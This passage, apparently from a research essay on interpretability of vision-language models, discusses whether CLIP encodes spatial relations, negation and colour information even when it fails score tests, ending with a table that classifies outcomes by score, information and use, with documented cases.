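The hardest outcome to establish is that a model fails the score test and doesn't encode the information at all. WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, once looked like an example because the small network that Kang and colleagues trained on CLIP's output vectors did no better than chance. Koishigarina and colleagues later trained their linear map on half of WhatsUp, using captions with the wrong spatial relation, and it reached 54% on the other half, compared with 31% for unmodified CLIP. Both halves come from the same collection, so the map may have learned something specific to those pictures, but some of the information was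 evidently there. A probe may fail because it is too simple or has too few examples, so a different probe may succeed.

| Score test | Information | Use | Documented case | Access behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Present | Used | "No" in captions that CLIP clearly gets right, where substituting inner states changes the score (Quantmeyer and colleagues) | Weights |
| Passed | Present | Unused | Latents that closely match image features but can be set to zero without loss (Zhang and colleagues) | Weights |
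| Passed | Absent | None possible | A captioning model that gets 82.4% on SugarCrepe without the pictures | Scores from that model |
| Failed | Present | Unused by the score | Colours of familiar objects in CLIP's embeddings (Koishigarina and colleagues) | Vectors |
| Failed | Present | Used, but outweighed | "Not" in image searches, where the noun has a larger effect on the score | Vectors |
| Failed | Absent | None possible | No established case | Vectors or weights, and even then only if every reasonable probe fails |
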